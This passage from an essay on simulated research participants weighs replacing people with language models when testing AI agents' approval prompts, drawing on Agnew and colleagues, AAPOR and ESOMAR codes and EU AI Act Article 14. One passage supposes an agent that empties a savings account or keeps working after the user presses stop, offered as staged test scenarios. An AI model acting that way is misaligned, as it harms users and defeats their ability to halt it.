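Counting model runs as participants misleads readers, but honest labelling would not answer every objection to simulated participants. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing people with models conflicts with the reasons for involving people at all. It reviews 16 proposals to do so (13 papers and reports, and three commercial products). Fourteen promised faster or larger studies, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protection for participants.

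Agnew and colleagues accept that better models could remove some of the obstacles. One is that a model keeps the attitudes of the period it was trained on, so a model trained before 2018 would have missed the shift in social media users' privacy concerns that year. But they think no improvement in models can restore representation, inclusion or understanding.

### What accuracy would not restore

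Representation means that a project responds to the needs and views of the people it affects, while inclusion means that they have some power over it. Human participants have some power because they can refuse, withdraw, complain or report the researchers to an authority. When a model replaces them, control passes to whoever runs the model.

Neither value depends on accuracy. Even a perfect opinion poll could not replace an election, because voting also gives people control over the result. Similarly, a simulation that predicted every user's reaction to an approval prompt would give those users no say in how the team responded.

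Researchers understand participants by imagining themselves in a participant's place. Agnew and colleagues picture an alien that enters a usability laboratory, nudges the mouse and so records a choice between two websites. The researcher has a data point but no reason to think it expresses a preference. Models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human text, but Agnew and colleagues still doubt that anyone can imagine being in a model's place.

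This last objection is partly about accuracy, so it weakens if a simulation has a long record of correct predictions. Such a record still would not explain why people behaved as they did.

The objection about inclusion also applies less strongly to ordinary usability tests, because they give participants very little power. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment only judged requests that the researchers had written. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise participation in which people are present but have no influence. Replacing such a volunteer with a simulated one loses less than replacing someone who helps decide what an agent may do.

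Even so, people in a test can show that the researchers' assumptions are wrong. In Yan's study, most of the people who decided on every action allowed the phone call to the airport that Yan had counted as overreach. A model's click could raise the same doubt about Yan's definition, but people have a claim to be heard because they will have to live with agents that follow such definitions.

### What a consent dialog is for

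A consent dialog exists to let a person decide. A company that could perfectly predict which customers would agree to share their data still wouldn't have their permission. If the dialog is tested on simulated participants, real users still make that decision when they later use it, but they may lose their influence over which options it includes.

In the invoice case, a user might want to send the file without the raw rows, which neither Allow nor Deny does. A simulated reviewer could suggest the same option, but the team still has to decide whether to build it and how many leaks to tolerate to get faster approvals. Those decisions depend on whose interests count. The suppliers whose data is in report.csv have an interest too, though they will never see the dialog and an ordinary usability test would also leave them out.

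Agnew and colleagues recommend that participants help set a project's aims and then check whether their simulated substitutes represent them. The invoice team could talk to a few finance workers and suppliers before it writes either prompt.

### Sparing people from harm

Simulation also has an ethical advantage. Baltes and colleagues point out that a question that would make a person relive past trauma doesn't harm a model, though they find no compelling evidence that models can accurately simulate participants. Aher and colleagues suggested using simulations to study what to say to someone who is suicidal. Agnew and colleagues concede that the technical faults of models, which undermine the other three motives for replacing participants, don't undermine the motive of protecting them from harm.

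A team could use simulated users to rehearse scenarios in which an agent empties a savings account or keeps working after the user presses stop. Real participants might be badly frightened if they believed this was happening, and might react differently if they knew it was staged. Simulated runs would show whether the log records the event and what the agent tries next, without distressing anyone.

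Most tests of approval prompts are much milder, so this argument rarely justifies leaving people out. Anthropic staged its dangerous commands without telling the testers which behaviour it was measuring. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), directs researchers not to mislead participants unnecessarily, but allows them to withhold information that could bias the answers if they tell participants who ask that they can't reveal everything.

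For the most distressing scenarios, the reason for not testing people also prevents a team from collecting the human results it needs to check the simulation. If the simulation is wrong, the harm falls on users who never agreed to a test. Suppose a realistic scare would upset 5 of 100 volunteers, whom the researchers could look after and debrief. If the team relies on simulation instead and the released prompt fails 1% of 100,000 users, 1,000 people suffer a real loss. A milder human test, in which mistakes cost participants part of a small bonus, could provide some of the missing evidence.

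### When a team has no time or budget

*The Use of Large Language Models in HCI* (Salminen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the spread of simulated users to problems in user research. It cites an industry report in which 64% of user-experience teams were short of time, 46% were short of money and 31% found it hard to recruit participants. Simulated users also let a team avoid consent forms, privacy paperwork and the wait for an ethics board. Companies often can't measure the value of a user study, so a fluent quotation from a model looks as useful on a slide as one from a customer.

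The strength of the cost argument depends on who the users are. Comparing two prompts with 980 people would cost $4,900 at $5 each. With security specialists at $200 each, it would cost $196,000, and the team might never find enough of them. In that case, the team could run a smaller human study and make a narrower claim.

Human studies leave people out too. For example, the participants in the dark-pattern study by Guo and colleagues were mostly young. Adding a 75-year-old persona to a simulation costs almost nothing, but models imitate some groups poorly. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for AAPOR, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) suspect that models are least accurate at simulating the people who cost the most to reach, so simulation may be least reliable where it would save the most money.

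Salminen and colleagues tentatively accept simulated users for piloting research on familiar products whose users are fairly similar to one another. They advise against them for new products, unpredictable uses and marginalised groups. By that standard, simulated users are poorly suited to studying an approval prompt for a new kind of agent. They also doubt that a warning label is enough, because designers may remember what a simulated user said but forget that the user was simulated.

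### What official texts require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires these systems, including their interfaces, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

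Under the amended Article 113, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. They would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that reconciles invoices.

Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. It sets no number of people for testing the interface used for these checks, and it doesn't mention user tests or simulated participants.

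The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, keep the provider's duty to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including with Article 14. Simulated reviewers alone would be weak evidence for a claim about what people can do. But Article 14 sets no threshold for effective oversight. A provider could argue that a visible stop button makes effective oversight possible. A critic could reply that Anthropic's testers were also free to refuse the dangerous command, and most of them approved it. The wording of Article 14 doesn't settle which reading is right.

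The amendments also allow exceptions for some products whose own safety laws give at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these exceptions, so Article 14 may not apply in full to every high-risk product.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors in medical devices recommends testing the final design with people who represent the intended users, including at least 15 from each distinct user group. The guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may show by other means that a device is safe to use. Its term "simulated use" refers to real people using the device in staged conditions. The guidance predates today's language models and doesn't address simulated participants.

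A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that 10% of users would make, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that 1% would make.

European data-protection law requires companies to explain their use of personal data in clear and intelligible language. The transparency guidelines that European data-protection authorities finalised in 2018 suggest, but don't require, checking this with methods such as user panels, readability tests and discussions with consumer groups. The guidelines don't address simulated participants either. A company might present simulated readers as a more elaborate readability test. Simulated readers could help it find difficult sentences, but they wouldn't show that its customers understood the notice.

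### What research bodies require

Professional bodies have responded faster than regulators. Since June 2026, AAPOR's code has defined participants as human beings and excluded digital twins and other generated responses. Under the code, researchers must identify such responses and explain how they produced them. If a sample mixes people and models, they must say so and give the number of human responses. They also should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI.

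Rothschild and colleagues, whose task force proposed the new disclosure rules, advise against reporting the number of simulated responses. The runs aren't independent, and their number depends on technical details such as retries. The invoice team could still list its 5,000 runs alongside the model's settings, where readers wouldn't mistake them for a sample.

The task force regards replacing people entirely as the riskiest use of simulated respondents, and compares pretesting a questionnaire to getting help from a colleague. It generally doesn't require researchers to disclose that kind of help, but they must disclose when AI acts as a respondent. This leaves some doubt about whether they must disclose simulated reviewers who only helped to find ambiguous wording, and mentioning them in the methods section would resolve it. For studies that others should be able to reproduce, the task force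 also wants researchers to state whether the system remembered earlier interactions. In a test of approval prompts, readers would then know whether the simulated reviewers could remember past prompts and grow used to them.

The ICC/ESOMAR international market-research code (2025) binds members of ESOMAR, a worldwide research association, and members of other bodies that adopt it. Members must tell clients when they use synthetic personas and how far people supervised the work. Clients include other departments of the same company, so members must also tell a product manager who commissions an internal study. Anyone publishing findings must disclose whether AI or synthetic data played a significant part.

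These codes regulate how researchers describe simulated participants but don't ban them. They aren't law, and a product team outside any research association may never have agreed to follow one. A team could therefore test an approval prompt only on models and release it without breaking any of these codes, as long as it disclosed that no person took part.

The codes also protect people whose data goes into a simulation. In *Code in Action*, Courtright explains how the standards of the Insights Association, an American industry body, apply to simulated respondents. She warns that building them from participants' data may go well beyond what those participants agreed to. She advises researchers to mention modelling in consent forms, anonymise the data, and check whether the output could identify anyone.

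A digital twin, then, does involve a real person to some extent. If the invoice team builds personas from its users' past approvals, it should first check whether those users agreed to that use. AAPOR's code gives participants the right to refuse any question, but a twin may answer questions that the person it models would have refused, and that person may never learn of them.
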